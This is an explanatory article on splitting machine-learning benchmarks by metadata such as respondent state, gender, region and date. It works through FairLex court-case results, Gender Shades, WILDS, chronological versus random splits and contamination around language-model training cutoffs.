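# Splitting benchmarks by author, date, country or outcome: what the differences between groups show

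## What does it mean to split a benchmark by metadata?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare machine-learning models. On most benchmarks, a model's result is a single number, the average score over all the problems. Splitting a benchmark by metadata means grouping the problems by a recorded fact about them, such as their author or year, and then either scoring each group separately or keeping some groups out of the model's training.

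Court cases are a useful example because courts keep good records. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Each judgment contains the facts of the case, the ruling, the date, the names of the judges and the respondent state (the one accused). A judgment can become one benchmark item, in which the model receives the facts and has to predict the ruling. The court's actual ruling is the item's label, the answer that counts as correct. The date, the judges and the state are its metadata, which are recorded facts about the item that are not part of the item itself. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) used about 11,000 of the court's cases in this way in *FairLex*, with the applicant's age and gender as further metadata.

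Researchers divide a benchmark's items into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to test the model. In a random split, chance alone decides which set each item goes into.

### One average, two slices

Suppose a trained model predicts the outcome of ten test cases, five against State A and five against State B.

| Case | Year | Respondent state | Court's ruling | Model's prediction | Correct? |
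|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2017 | A | violation | violation | yes |
| 2 | 2017 | A | violation | violation | yes |
| 3 | 2018 | A | violation | violation | yes |
| 4 | 2018 | A | violation | violation | yes |
| 5 | 2018 | A | no violation | no violation | yes |
| 6 | 2017 | B | violation | violation | yes |
| 7 | 2017 | B | no violation | violation | no |
| 8 | 2017 | B | no violation | no violation | yes |
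| 9 | 2018 | B | violation | violation | yes |
| 10 | 2018 | B | no violation | violation | no |

Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A slice is the set of test items that share one metadata value, scored separately after training. The model's accuracy is 100% on the State A slice and 60% on the State B slice, a gap of 40 percentage points. The worst-group score is the lowest score of any slice, here 60%. If we slice the same ten predictions by year, the gap disappears, because the model gets four of five right in both 2017 and 2018.

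The gap also depends on the metric. In both of its errors, the model predicted a violation where the court found none. Precision is the share of the model's "violation" predictions that are right (6 of 8, or 75%), and recall is the share of real violations that it catches (6 of 6, or 100%). Precision is 100% for State A and 50% for State B, a larger gap than the one in accuracy. Recall is 100% for both, so a report that gave only recall would show no gap between the two states.

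The F1 score combines precision and recall by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the label "violation", F1 is 0.86. For "no violation", the model has a precision of 100% but a recall of 50%, so F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.76, and gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

That weighting matters because of the base rate, which is the share of items in a slice that have a given true label. For violations, it is 80% in State A and 40% in State B. A program that always answered "violation" would therefore score 80% accuracy on State A and 40% on State B, the same 40-point gap as the trained model's, without having learned anything about either state. Its accuracy over all ten cases would be 60%, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.38, because its F1 for "no violation" is zero. Chalkidis and colleagues report macro-F1 to avoid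 favouring the most common labels.

There is also more than one way to state a gap, and this alone often makes numbers from different papers incomparable. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The absolute difference is only 9 percentage points, but the error rate is ten times as high for non-binary people. Other papers use the standard deviation across groups, which for the two states' accuracies would be 20 points, while the difference between them is 40.

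### Slicing and holding out

People use "split" for two different operations. One is slicing, as in the table, where the model is already trained, the test set is fixed, and the evaluator changes only how the scores are added up, to find out which groups the model serves worse.

In a held-out split, researchers use metadata to choose which cases go into the training set. They might train a model on judgments up to 2016 and test it on later ones, or train it on some judges' cases and test it on those of others. This tests whether what the model has learned carries over to years, authors or places that were absent from its training data. A random split cannot test this, because it puts cases from every year and every judge in both the training and test sets.

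Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets ranging from wildlife photographs to computer code, put the distinction formally. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is whatever one metadata value picks out: a hospital, a year, a country. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d of inputs and labels. The training data follow the mixture

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

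where q_d is the share of domain d, and the test data follow the same formula with different shares. This is one form of distribution shift, the general name for a difference between two sets of data in their inputs, their labels or the relation between the two. Even a change in the shares alone can move a score a long way. If the model in the table keeps its accuracy of 100% on State A and 60% on State B, it averages 96% on a test set with nine State A cases to every State B case, and 64% when the proportions are reversed.

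Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for cases where all the test domains also occur in training, and they usually judge a model by its worst domain. Slicing suits this problem. "Domain generalization", their term for cases where none of the test domains occur in training, needs a held-out split, and they usually judge a model by its average over the new domains.

Splitting a benchmark by metadata can reveal large differences in accuracy. One dataset contains online comments, labelled as toxic or not, with metadata on which demographic identities each comment mentions. A standard model classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but 56.0% in the group where it did worst. Another dataset contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. A standard model detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy on new images from the hospitals in its training set and 70.3% on images from a hospital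 outside it.

In the hospital comparison, the new hospital's images may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues argue that a fair measure of the shift keeps the test data the same and changes only the training data. They did this with a dataset of wheat-field photographs, in which a model has to find each wheat head. Some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart however the model was trained. A model trained without images from the test countries scored 49.6% in those countries, while a second model trained with some of their images scored 63.3%. Difficult fields cannot explain that difference, because both models were tested on them.

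A benchmark can also combine the two operations. For satellite images, the same researchers held out years by training on pictures from before 2013 and testing on pictures from 2016 onwards. They then sliced the results by region, scoring each region of the world separately.

### Where the practice comes from

Medical researchers reported results by group before machine-learning researchers did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug companies to break down clinical-trial results by age, race and gender (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, 2018). Face-recognition researchers had been comparing error rates across groups since the early 2000s, but the practice became famous later, through a test of three commercial products.

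*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a photographed face as male or female. In one existing US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a system could fail on nearly all of them and barely lower its average. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the balance of men and women in parliament and for the range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers then grouped them into "lighter" and "darker".

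In the spring 2017 test, overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. But the services misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but well over half of each product's errors. Splitting the results by gender or skin type alone would have shown a smaller gap. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

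Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether image quality alone could explain the gap, since the portraits from the African parliaments were generally of lower quality than the European ones. South Africa's portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and its parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern held on the South African portraits alone, where all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully account for the gap, but allowed that skin colour might stand in for something else, such as face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

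These results no longer describe the companies' products. Follow-up work found that the three companies had acted on the disparities, and in June 2022 Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company would retire gender classification from its general face service.

The name "disaggregated evaluation" came into wider use around the same time. Mitchell and colleagues used it when they proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a released model and give its performance for each group. The term usually refers to groups of people, but Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, point out that one can disaggregate by any set of groups. More recently, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to types of benchmark task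 and types of conversation with an AI agent. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes that users of language-model leaderboards choose their own slices and rank the models on those slices.

### The choices behind a split

A disaggregated evaluation is trivial to calculate but harder to design. Barocas and colleagues group the design decisions under why, who, when, what, where and how.

How far to trust a gap depends most on why the evaluation was done. A confirmatory evaluation starts from a stated hypothesis, such as that the model does worse on cases against State B, and has to account for everything else that could affect the score. An exploratory evaluation searches for differences worth investigating and does not aim at conclusive evidence. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so difficult to do. A post-hoc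 split, chosen after seeing the data or the results, is also exploratory, and anyone who tries enough metadata fields will find a gap by chance.

"Who" refers both to the people doing the evaluation and to the groups they compare. Outside evaluators tend to be more credible, but often they can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. Developers know how their systems work inside but seldom publish what they find. Gender Shades argues for comparing groups defined by combinations of attributes, though each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Kawano and colleagues start from the problem that a score based only on a group's own labels is imprecise when there are few of them.

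The evaluation can take place before a system's release, when there is still time to fix it, or afterwards. It can cover the whole system or one component. For example, a face-identification program works only on faces that a detection program has already found, so a test that uses only detected faces will miss any group the detector tends to overlook. The evaluation can also take place in a laboratory or where the system is used. Running a model on old judgments is a laboratory test, so it leaves out what a lawyer or clerk would do with the prediction.

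Comparing groups involves choosing the data, metric and statistical method, and above all deciding how to treat other factors that differ between the groups. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems, the systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people. The institute's report warned that the time elapsed between the two photographs in each pair also differed between the groups and might be the real cause. Similarly, if most court complaints against State A concern slow trials and most against State B concern prison conditions, a gap between the states may come from the difference in subject matter.

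Barocas and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with this problem. The evaluator can take a sample that mirrors real use and accept that the cause of any gap stays unclear. The evaluator can instead hold the other factor constant, here by comparing only prison cases, but will then miss any gap that appears in other kinds of case. The most informative option is to include every kind of case and compare the states within each, which takes far more data with the right metadata. Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners on ten product teams at three technology companies, and found that they had trouble collecting suitable datasets, as well as choosing metrics and deciding which groups to examine.

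All of these choices rely on the labels being right. Barocas and colleagues warn that if the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, the results can be meaningless no matter how careful the design is.

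## What did splitting court-case benchmarks by state, region and decision direction show?

FairLex, the source of the European Court example, is a set of four court-case benchmarks. Chalkidis and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from existing collections of judgments to test whether language models classify legal texts equally well for different groups. They counted a classifier as fair if its performance differed little between groups, and they measured unfairness by the size of that difference.

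### Four courts and ten attributes

| Court | What the model predicts | Training cases | Test cases | Attributes (groups scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Which articles of the Convention the state violated, if any | 9,000 (2001–2016) | 1,000 (2017–2019) | Respondent state (2), applicant's gender (2), applicant's age (3) |
| US Supreme Court | Which of 14 issue areas the case concerns | 7,417 (1946–1982) | 931 (1991–2016) | Type of respondent (4), direction of the decision (2) |
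| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Whether the court approved or dismissed the request | 59,709 (2000–2014) | 17,357 (2017–2020) | Language (3), legal area (4), region (8) |
| Chinese criminal courts | Severity of the crime, in six bands of prison term | 80,000 (2013–2017) | 12,000 (2018) | Defendant's gender (2), region (7) |

The exact case counts come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FairLex"*, the documentation hosted with the data. For all four courts, the model trains on older cases and is tested on newer ones, and cases from the years in between are used to decide when to stop training. FairLex therefore splits the cases by date and then compares groups within the newer test cases.

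In the US task, unlike the others, the model reads the court's finished opinion and has to identify its subject. The direction of the decision, liberal or conservative, describes how the case ended, and the model does not have to predict it.

Some of the groups came directly from court records, such as the Swiss languages and the Chinese regions. Chalkidis and colleagues had to construct others. They divided the European states into Central and Eastern European states (80% of the training cases) and the rest, mainly because the court finds violations by the first group far more often. They took applicants' ages from birth years in the text and their gender from pronouns and words such as "husband". This left 31% of the training cases without an age and 37% without a gender. The model still trained on those cases, but they do not count towards the group scores.

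The models were small versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Chalkidis and colleagues first trained each one further on text from the relevant court. Because a case can run to thousands of words, the models processed each paragraph separately and then combined the results. The researchers repeated each training run five times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

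### The gaps in 2022

The largest gap was in Switzerland, where the model scored 83.4 macro-F1 on penal-law cases and 56.9 on public-law cases. Social law (70.8) and civil law (66.4) fell in between. At the European Court, the model scored 70.2 on cases against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 on cases against the rest. It scored higher on women's cases (60.6) than on men's (54.4). Its score was lower for applicants aged 35 or under (46.2) than for the middle age group (59.7) or older applicants (56.5).

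Most other gaps were smaller. On US Supreme Court cases, the model scored 80.8 for conservative decisions and 76.2 for liberal ones. Its scores on Swiss cases ranged from 63.9 to 73.6 by region, and from 65.2 for Italian to 70.6 for French by language. In China, the model scored 66.8 on cases from Beijing and 56.4 on those from Sichuan, but its scores for men and women were 0.2 points apart.

These figures are from the paper's tables. The text contains misprints. For example, it reports a gender gap of 16.2 points at the European Court, but the scores in the table differ by 6.2.

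### The search for causes

Chalkidis and colleagues tested three possible explanations that could apply to any attribute.

A shortage of training cases doesn't consistently explain why the model does worse on some groups. By the researchers' count, the group with the fewest training cases had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. Gender in China would be a fifth, by a margin of 0.2 points. Women brought 23% of the European training cases with a known gender, yet the model scored higher on their cases than on men's. Swiss public law had the most training cases of the four legal areas and the lowest score.

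Another possibility is that the mix of labels changed more for some groups than for others between the training years and the test years. The researchers measured this drift with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Groups with more drift did not generally score lower. At the European Court, drift was greater for women than for men (0.26 against 0.17), and in Swiss public law it was close to zero.

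The third explanation is that some groups contain more cases from classes the model predicts poorly. For each group, Chalkidis and colleagues calculated the share of test cases belonging to the model's worst class. The shares were similar in most splits, but for the European states they were 7% in the eastern group and 57% in the rest. The paper does not name this class. It is plausibly "no violation", given how the researchers drew the groups, and if so, the gap between the state groups partly reflects their different outcomes. In the US decision-direction split, conservative decisions had both the larger share of worst-class cases (17% against 8%) and the higher score, although Chalkidis and colleagues count this split as one where a larger share accompanies worse performance.

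They then asked whether a gap on one attribute could really be a gap on another. Women might score higher, for instance, because more of them complained about eastern states. In fact the proportions were almost the same, at 83% of men and 81% of women. The researchers also scored combinations of the two attributes:

| Applicant | Central and Eastern European states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 55.8 | 35.1 |
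| Women | 61.3 | 47.1 |
| Aged 35 or under | 48.1 | 44.2 |
| Middle age group | 61.0 | 34.7 |

Women's cases scored higher than men's in both groups of states, so the choice of state does not explain the gender gap. The age gap is less consistent. Younger applicants' cases scored 13 points lower than the middle age group's against eastern states, but 9.5 points higher against the other states.

In Switzerland, 42% of the cases from the Federation itself concerned public law, the hardest area, compared with 27% of those from Eastern Switzerland. Scores were still higher for Eastern Switzerland within both public and penal law, and Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that legal area did not explain the regional gap. This holds for which region scored higher, but the size of the gap varied greatly by legal area, from 1.4 points in public law (55.9 against 54.5) to 14.2 in penal law (87.0 against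 72.8). The gap between French and Italian cases was also much smaller in public law (1.2 points) than in penal law (13.0).

The best-supported explanation for any of these gaps comes from an earlier paper on the Swiss data. In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) trained a different set of models on the German-language cases and found nearly the same difference, 82.6 for penal law and 53.7 for public law. The court had approved 21.0% of the penal requests and 20.6% of the public-law ones, so the base rate cannot explain the difference. Legal experts told them that Swiss penal rulings are more uniform, with fewer outliers, which makes them easier to predict. Niklaus and colleagues also suggested that the facts of a penal case may give the model more information, since court clerks estimated that writing up the facts takes about 45% of the drafting time in penal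 cases and about 10% in general. Neither explanation has much to do with how the model treats different groups.

### Training a model to close the gap

Standard training minimises the average error over all training cases, so a small group has little influence on the result. Chalkidis and colleagues tried several methods that use the group labels during training. All of them draw the same number of cases from each group at every training step. One method does only that, while the others also change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and λ sets the strength of a penalty.

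- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, Σ w_g L_g. After each step it multiplies every weight w_g by exp(L_g) and rescales the weights, so the groups with the highest losses count for more.
- V-REx (risk extrapolation) minimises the average loss plus λ × Var(L_1, …, L_G), which penalises differences between the group losses.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for an internal representation of the text from which the same final classifier works best in every group, and adds a penalty where it does not.
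- Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to guess the group from the main model's internal representation. The main model minimises its own loss minus λ times the second classifier's loss, which pushes it to discard information about the group.

To compare the methods, the researchers used the standard deviation of the group scores, which they call group disparity:

GD = √[ (1/G) Σ (F_i − F̄)² ]

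G is the number of groups, F_i is the macro-F1 of group i, and F̄ is the mean of the group scores. With two groups, GD is half the gap between their scores, so the European Court's gender gap of 6.2 points gives a GD of 3.1.

| Split | Training method | Mean macro-F1 | Group disparity | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court, state | standard | 53.2 | 8.3 | 44.9 |
| European Court, state | group DRO | 55.0 | 5.2 | 49.8 |
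| Switzerland, language | standard | 67.8 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Switzerland, language | group DRO | 70.5 | 0.6 | 69.9 |
| Switzerland, legal area | standard | 69.4 | 9.6 | 56.9 |
| Switzerland, legal area | group DRO | 57.5 | 5.6 | 52.6 |
| US, decision direction | standard | 78.1 | 1.6 | 76.6 |
| US, decision direction | adversarial removal | 41.0 | 0.8 | 40.3 |

Group DRO helped in the first two splits. For Swiss legal areas, it reduced the disparity by making the model worse overall, and even the worst group's score fell by four points. Adversarial removal halved the disparity between liberal and conservative decisions but also nearly halved the scores. A low group disparity (GD) therefore means little if the worst group's score has also dropped.

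No method did best across the datasets, and standard training was often as good as any of them. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that these methods had worked in controlled experiments. In FairLex, both the groups and the labels are unbalanced, and their proportions change between the training and test years. Any such method would probably also be limited in how much it could help with a split like Swiss legal area. If public-law rulings are harder to predict from the facts, giving them more weight in training does not add the missing information.

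### Confidence as well as accuracy

Santosh and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, returned to FairLex to study whether a model's confidence is equally reliable across groups. Suppose a model gets six of eight cases right for both men and women, but has low confidence in its errors about men and high confidence in its errors about women. A lawyer who checks only the low-confidence predictions will miss more of the errors about women, even though accuracy is equal.

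They studied this through selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence here is the highest probability the model assigns to any label. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area under it is better. European Court cases can involve several articles at once, which Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) had handled in *The Craft of Selective Prediction* by treating each article as a separate yes-or-no question and averaging the results.

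Santosh and Chowdhury report areas that differ greatly between groups. In the Chinese data, the area is 1,887 for men and 151 for women, although macro-F1 is almost the same for both. They took this as a sign that confidence is poorly calibrated for men, and concluded more generally that models are often overconfident about well-represented groups.

Group size is a more likely explanation. If coverage and risk both run from 0 to 1, the area under the curve cannot exceed 1, so these figures must be on some other scale. The same thing happens in Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, which Santosh and Chowdhury cite for one of their measures. There, one BERT model has an area of 33.8 on a task with about 400 test items and 514.8 on one with about 9,800, even though the plotted risk stays below 0.2 for both. It looks as if the calculation adds up the risk over all the items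 without dividing by their number. The Swiss languages offer a check, because Niklaus and colleagues give the number of test cases in each:

| Language | Test cases | Reported area | Area divided by cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9,725 | 646.6 | 0.066 |
| French | 6,820 | 485.5 | 0.071 |
| Italian | 812 | 40.8 | 0.050 |

The reported area for German is 16 times that for Italian, but only about a third larger per case. In China, the area for men is 12.5 times that for women, and men have 12.2 times as many training cases. The raw areas are not comparable across groups of different sizes, and they do not support the conclusion about overconfidence.

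Even a corrected area would depend on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, show this for a similar curve with two invented classifiers, each tested on ten items. One gets six right and the other nine, yet their areas are almost identical (0.863 and 0.865), because the first classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than random and the second's does so worse than random.

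Gu and Hopkins propose a measure called refinement, which is computed over every pair of one right and one wrong answer. Santosh and Chowdhury use a version that gives the percentage of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Zero is perfect, and random confidence would give 50. In the example, the first classifier has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs and misorders 7 of them (29%), while the second misorders 7 of 9 (78%). Refinement does not grow with group size, so it is the better basis for comparison.

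By this measure, the model's confidence was less useful for the European states outside the eastern group, where a wrong answer had the higher confidence in 27.6% of pairs, compared with 10.3% for the eastern states. The raw areas (1.9 and 13.4) suggest the opposite. Refinement was also worse for Swiss public law (33.3%), where predictions were less accurate, than for penal law (20.2%). At the European Court, the figures for men and women were close, at 10.4% and 12.5%.

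Santosh and Chowdhury also compared the court-specific models with general-purpose ones that had no extra training on court texts. The extra training improved both macro-F1 and refinement in most groups. In Swiss public law, for example, it cut the share of misordered pairs from 42.3% to 33.3%.

### The same splits three years later

Santosh and Chowdhury also list macro-F1 for each group, using the same data and court-specific models as the 2022 study. Comparing the two papers' tables shows how well the original gaps replicate. In this table, a gap is the first group's score minus the second's.

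| Groups compared | 2022 scores | 2022 gap | 2025 scores | 2025 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court: eastern states, other states | 70.2, 48.7 | +21.5 | 50.3, 43.8 | +6.5 |
| European Court: men, women | 54.4, 60.6 | −6.2 | 48.2, 45.1 | +3.1 |
| US: liberal, conservative decisions | 76.2, 80.8 | −4.6 | 84.3, 81.8 | +2.5 |
| Switzerland: penal, public law | 83.4, 56.9 | +26.5 | 82.1, 56.5 | +25.6 |
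| Switzerland: French, Italian | 70.6, 65.2 | +5.4 | 71.4, 64.1 | +7.3 |
| China: Beijing, Sichuan | 66.8, 56.4 | +10.4 | 65.6, 56.0 | +9.6 |

The Swiss and Chinese gaps are almost the same in the 2022 and 2025 papers. At the European Court, the gap between states shrinks by more than two thirds. The gender gap there reverses, so the model appears to serve men worse than women in the 2022 paper but better in the 2025 paper. The gap between liberal and conservative decisions in the United States also reverses.

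The two studies followed nearly the same procedure. Both used the same date ranges, learning rate and batch size, trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged five runs. One difference is that Chalkidis and colleagues list "10+1" classes for the European Court, apparently ten articles plus "no violation", while Santosh and Chowdhury list ten. The extra class cannot account for much of the change. If the 2025 model had also been scored on an eleventh class and got it perfectly right, its score for the eastern states would rise from 50.3 to (10 × 50.3 + 100) / 11 = 54.8, still more than 15 points below the 2022 figure. And the US gap reversed even though both papers describe the same 14 classes for the US cases.

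The test cases were the same, so sampling is not the explanation either, which leaves some difference in the training or the scoring code. Scores are more sensitive to such details when test sets are small. The European and US sets have about 1,000 cases each, compared with 12,000 in the Chinese set and 17,357 in the Swiss set. Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, so each of eleven classes can contribute up to nine points to the score, however rare it is. If an article never comes up in one group's test cases, the scoring software may count it as zero or leave it out, and this difference alone could change the group's score by several points.

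The 2022 figure of 70.2 for the eastern states is especially doubtful. The same paper's table of training methods also covers standard training, but its mean of 53.2 and disparity of 8.3 imply scores of 61.5 and 44.9 for the two groups of states, a gap of 16.6 points instead of 21.5.

The 2025 reversals also appeared in the general-purpose models, which did better on men's cases (48.4 against 43.9) and on liberal decisions (81.2 against 76.4). This makes an unlucky training run a less likely cause, but it does not show which paper has the order right. The published evidence does not show whether models of this kind do worse on men's or women's cases at the European Court. The gap between states has the same direction in both papers, but its size is uncertain. The evidence for the penal-law gap is much stronger because the gap appeared in three papers with several kinds of model, though always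 on judgments from the same court.

A labelling mistake can also reverse the order of groups with similar scores. Chalkidis and colleagues (2022) list civil law at 66.4 and social law at 70.8, whereas Santosh and Chowdhury list civil law at 70.1 and social law at 64.9. The training shares and drift figures for the two areas are switched too, so one of the papers probably swapped the names. Earlier results from Niklaus and colleagues (65.9 for civil law, 69.4 for social law) fit the version in Chalkidis and colleagues.

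The conclusions about training methods also changed between the two studies. In 2022, every method that used group labels reduced the disparity between European states, from 8.3 to between 5.2 and 6.3. In 2025, the disparity was 3.25 with standard training, and only balanced sampling reduced it, to 3.14. Group DRO raised it to 4.22 and adversarial removal to 5.97. Different penalty strengths probably don't explain the change, because the example settings in the code from Chalkidis and colleagues use 0.5, the value that Santosh and Chowdhury chose. Group DRO did reduce the disparity between Swiss languages in both studies, from 2.1 to 0.6 in 2022 and from 3.0 to 1.7 in 2025.

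### Large language models on court cases

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) later used FairLex's European Court data to test eight much larger language models. They gave each model a fairness score from 0 to 1, based on its results by state, gender and age. The three smallest, versions of Meta's LLaMA with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The other five, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, scored between 0.21 and 0.43.

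Choosing a small model for a court on that basis would be rash. A model that performs poorly for everyone can have small gaps, as adversarial removal did on the US cases, and the fairness score alone does not rule this out. Mekky and colleagues also found that fairness in one field did not predict fairness in another. The same LLaMA models scored only 0.18 to 0.35 on medical questions that varied the patient's gender and ethnicity.

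*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 language models on a benchmark of 177,100 altered descriptions of Chinese cases, covering 65 factors outside the law. Almost all of the models showed substantial inconsistency and bias, and were less accurate for some groups than for others. When two versions of a case differ only in such a factor, a change in the model's judgment cannot come from one group having harder cases, whereas a difference between groups of real judgments can.

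## What does splitting by date show?

FairLex splits its cases chronologically, training models on older cases and testing them on newer ones, so only patterns that outlast the training years can help. A random split would be an easier test. Suppose a court decides 50 complaints about the same prison in 2017. A random split would put most of them in the training set and a few in the test set, and the model could get those few right by recognising the prison. A lawyer who uses the model on next year's cases won't have that advantage.

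### Random and chronological splits

In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of split on European Court judgments summarised by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained BERT to predict which articles a state had violated and scored it with micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all articles before computing F1, so common articles count for more than rare ones.

| Split | Micro-F1 on training cases | Micro-F1 on test cases |
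|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Chronological | 0.737 | 0.677 |

BERT's test score was 0.119 lower with the chronological split than with the random one. But its score on the training cases was also 0.061 lower, so the older judgments may have been harder to learn from. The drop from training to test is a better measure of how poorly the learned patterns applied to the test cases, and it was 0.060 for the chronological split and 0.002 for the random one. Cao and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a system that also looks up similar earlier judgments and favours recent ones. It scored 0.715 on the later cases, against 0.675 for BERT in the same experiments.

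Sometimes the task changes over the years. The Court of Justice of the European Union attaches short descriptive phrases to its judgments, and *EUROPA* (Salaün, Piedboeuf and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to generate them. For phrases that occur in the judgment's text, the model's F1 was 41.5 on a random split and 27.4 when trained on judgments up to 2010 and tested on those from 2016 onwards. The training judgments averaged 5.4 phrases each, while the later ones averaged 10.5. A model that has learned to generate five phrases per judgment will miss half the phrases in a judgment that has ten, even if all five are correct.

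A random split can even put two models in the wrong order. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tested small models of the time on seven language tasks, using both random splits and new samples of similar text. In all seven, the random split gave too favourable a picture. One of the models was a tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The researchers removed its final layer, which chooses the labels for a whole sentence together:

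| Tagger | Random split | New sample |
|---|---|---|
| With the final layer | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Without the final layer | 0.952 | 0.930 |

The new sample came from a different news agency, not from a later date, so the reversal is evidence against random splits in general. Three of the other tasks did use later text. The model that sorted headlines by genre eliminated 68.1% of a simple baseline's errors on the random split and 61.8% on the final year of data. The model that predicted emojis in tweets eliminated 12.5% of the baseline's errors on the random split and 9.1% on tweets from the day after the training data ended.

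How much a random split overstates a model's performance depends on the dates involved. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, October 2026) uses data on 40 million online ads shown over ten days in 2014. Liu trained three models on five days of data to predict clicks, then tested them on each of the next four days. The paper compares these results with those from a random split of all ten days, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one.

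On the first test day, the random split's AUC was about 0.014 higher for all three models. Over the four days, its advantage ranged from +0.0157 to −0.0042. When Liu moved the training window one day later, the advantage on the first test day shrank to between −0.0009 and +0.0008. Training size may explain part of the drop, because the random split had 20% more training data than the first window but only 1% more than the second.

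By log loss, another metric, the random split looked worse than the chronological one on two of the four days. Log loss is higher when a model gave less probability to what happened, and it depends heavily on the base rate. People clicked on 18.1% of the ads on the first test day and 15.2% two days later. A program that predicted the day's exact click rate for every ad would have a log loss of 0.472 on the first day and 0.427 on the later day, though it couldn't tell ads apart on either. When Liu divided each score by this baseline, most of the reversal disappeared.

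### Which date to split by

Many records have more than one date, and the date used for the split can change which cases end up in the test set. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, collected 42,112 clinical trials that had ended and reported results by September 2025. They first planned to train on the trials that started earliest and test on those that started latest. But a five-year trial that began in 2023 could not be in the data, because it was still running. The test set would have contained mainly short trials, which also tend to have fewer participants. Sorting by completion date instead made the training and test sets more alike. Splitting court cases by the date of the complaint causes the same problem, because the newest complaints that already have a judgment are the ones the court decided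 quickly.

Forecasting benchmarks can give away answers through the date by which their questions were resolved. Researchers often test models on old questions that already have an answer, to avoid waiting for events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If it appears in a set of questions resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because nobody could have confirmed a "no" by then. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers this way.

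### Before and after a language model's cutoff

Developers train a large language model on text up to a certain date, the training cutoff. Evaluators can split a benchmark by whether each item appeared before or after the cutoff, usually to look for contamination, which means that the training data contained test items or their answers. For example, court judgments are public, so a model may have read the ruling that it has to predict.

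GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with a stated training cutoff of October 2023, shows the typical pattern of scoring lower on coding tasks from after its cutoff. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), its success rate fell from 52.0% on tasks from before the cutoff to 32.8% on later ones in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. In Haskell and OCaml, which have much less public code, its success rate was low both before and after the cutoff. Harder new tasks would probably have lowered the scores in all four languages, so the results point towards memorisation, though the low Haskell and OCaml scores also had less room to fall.

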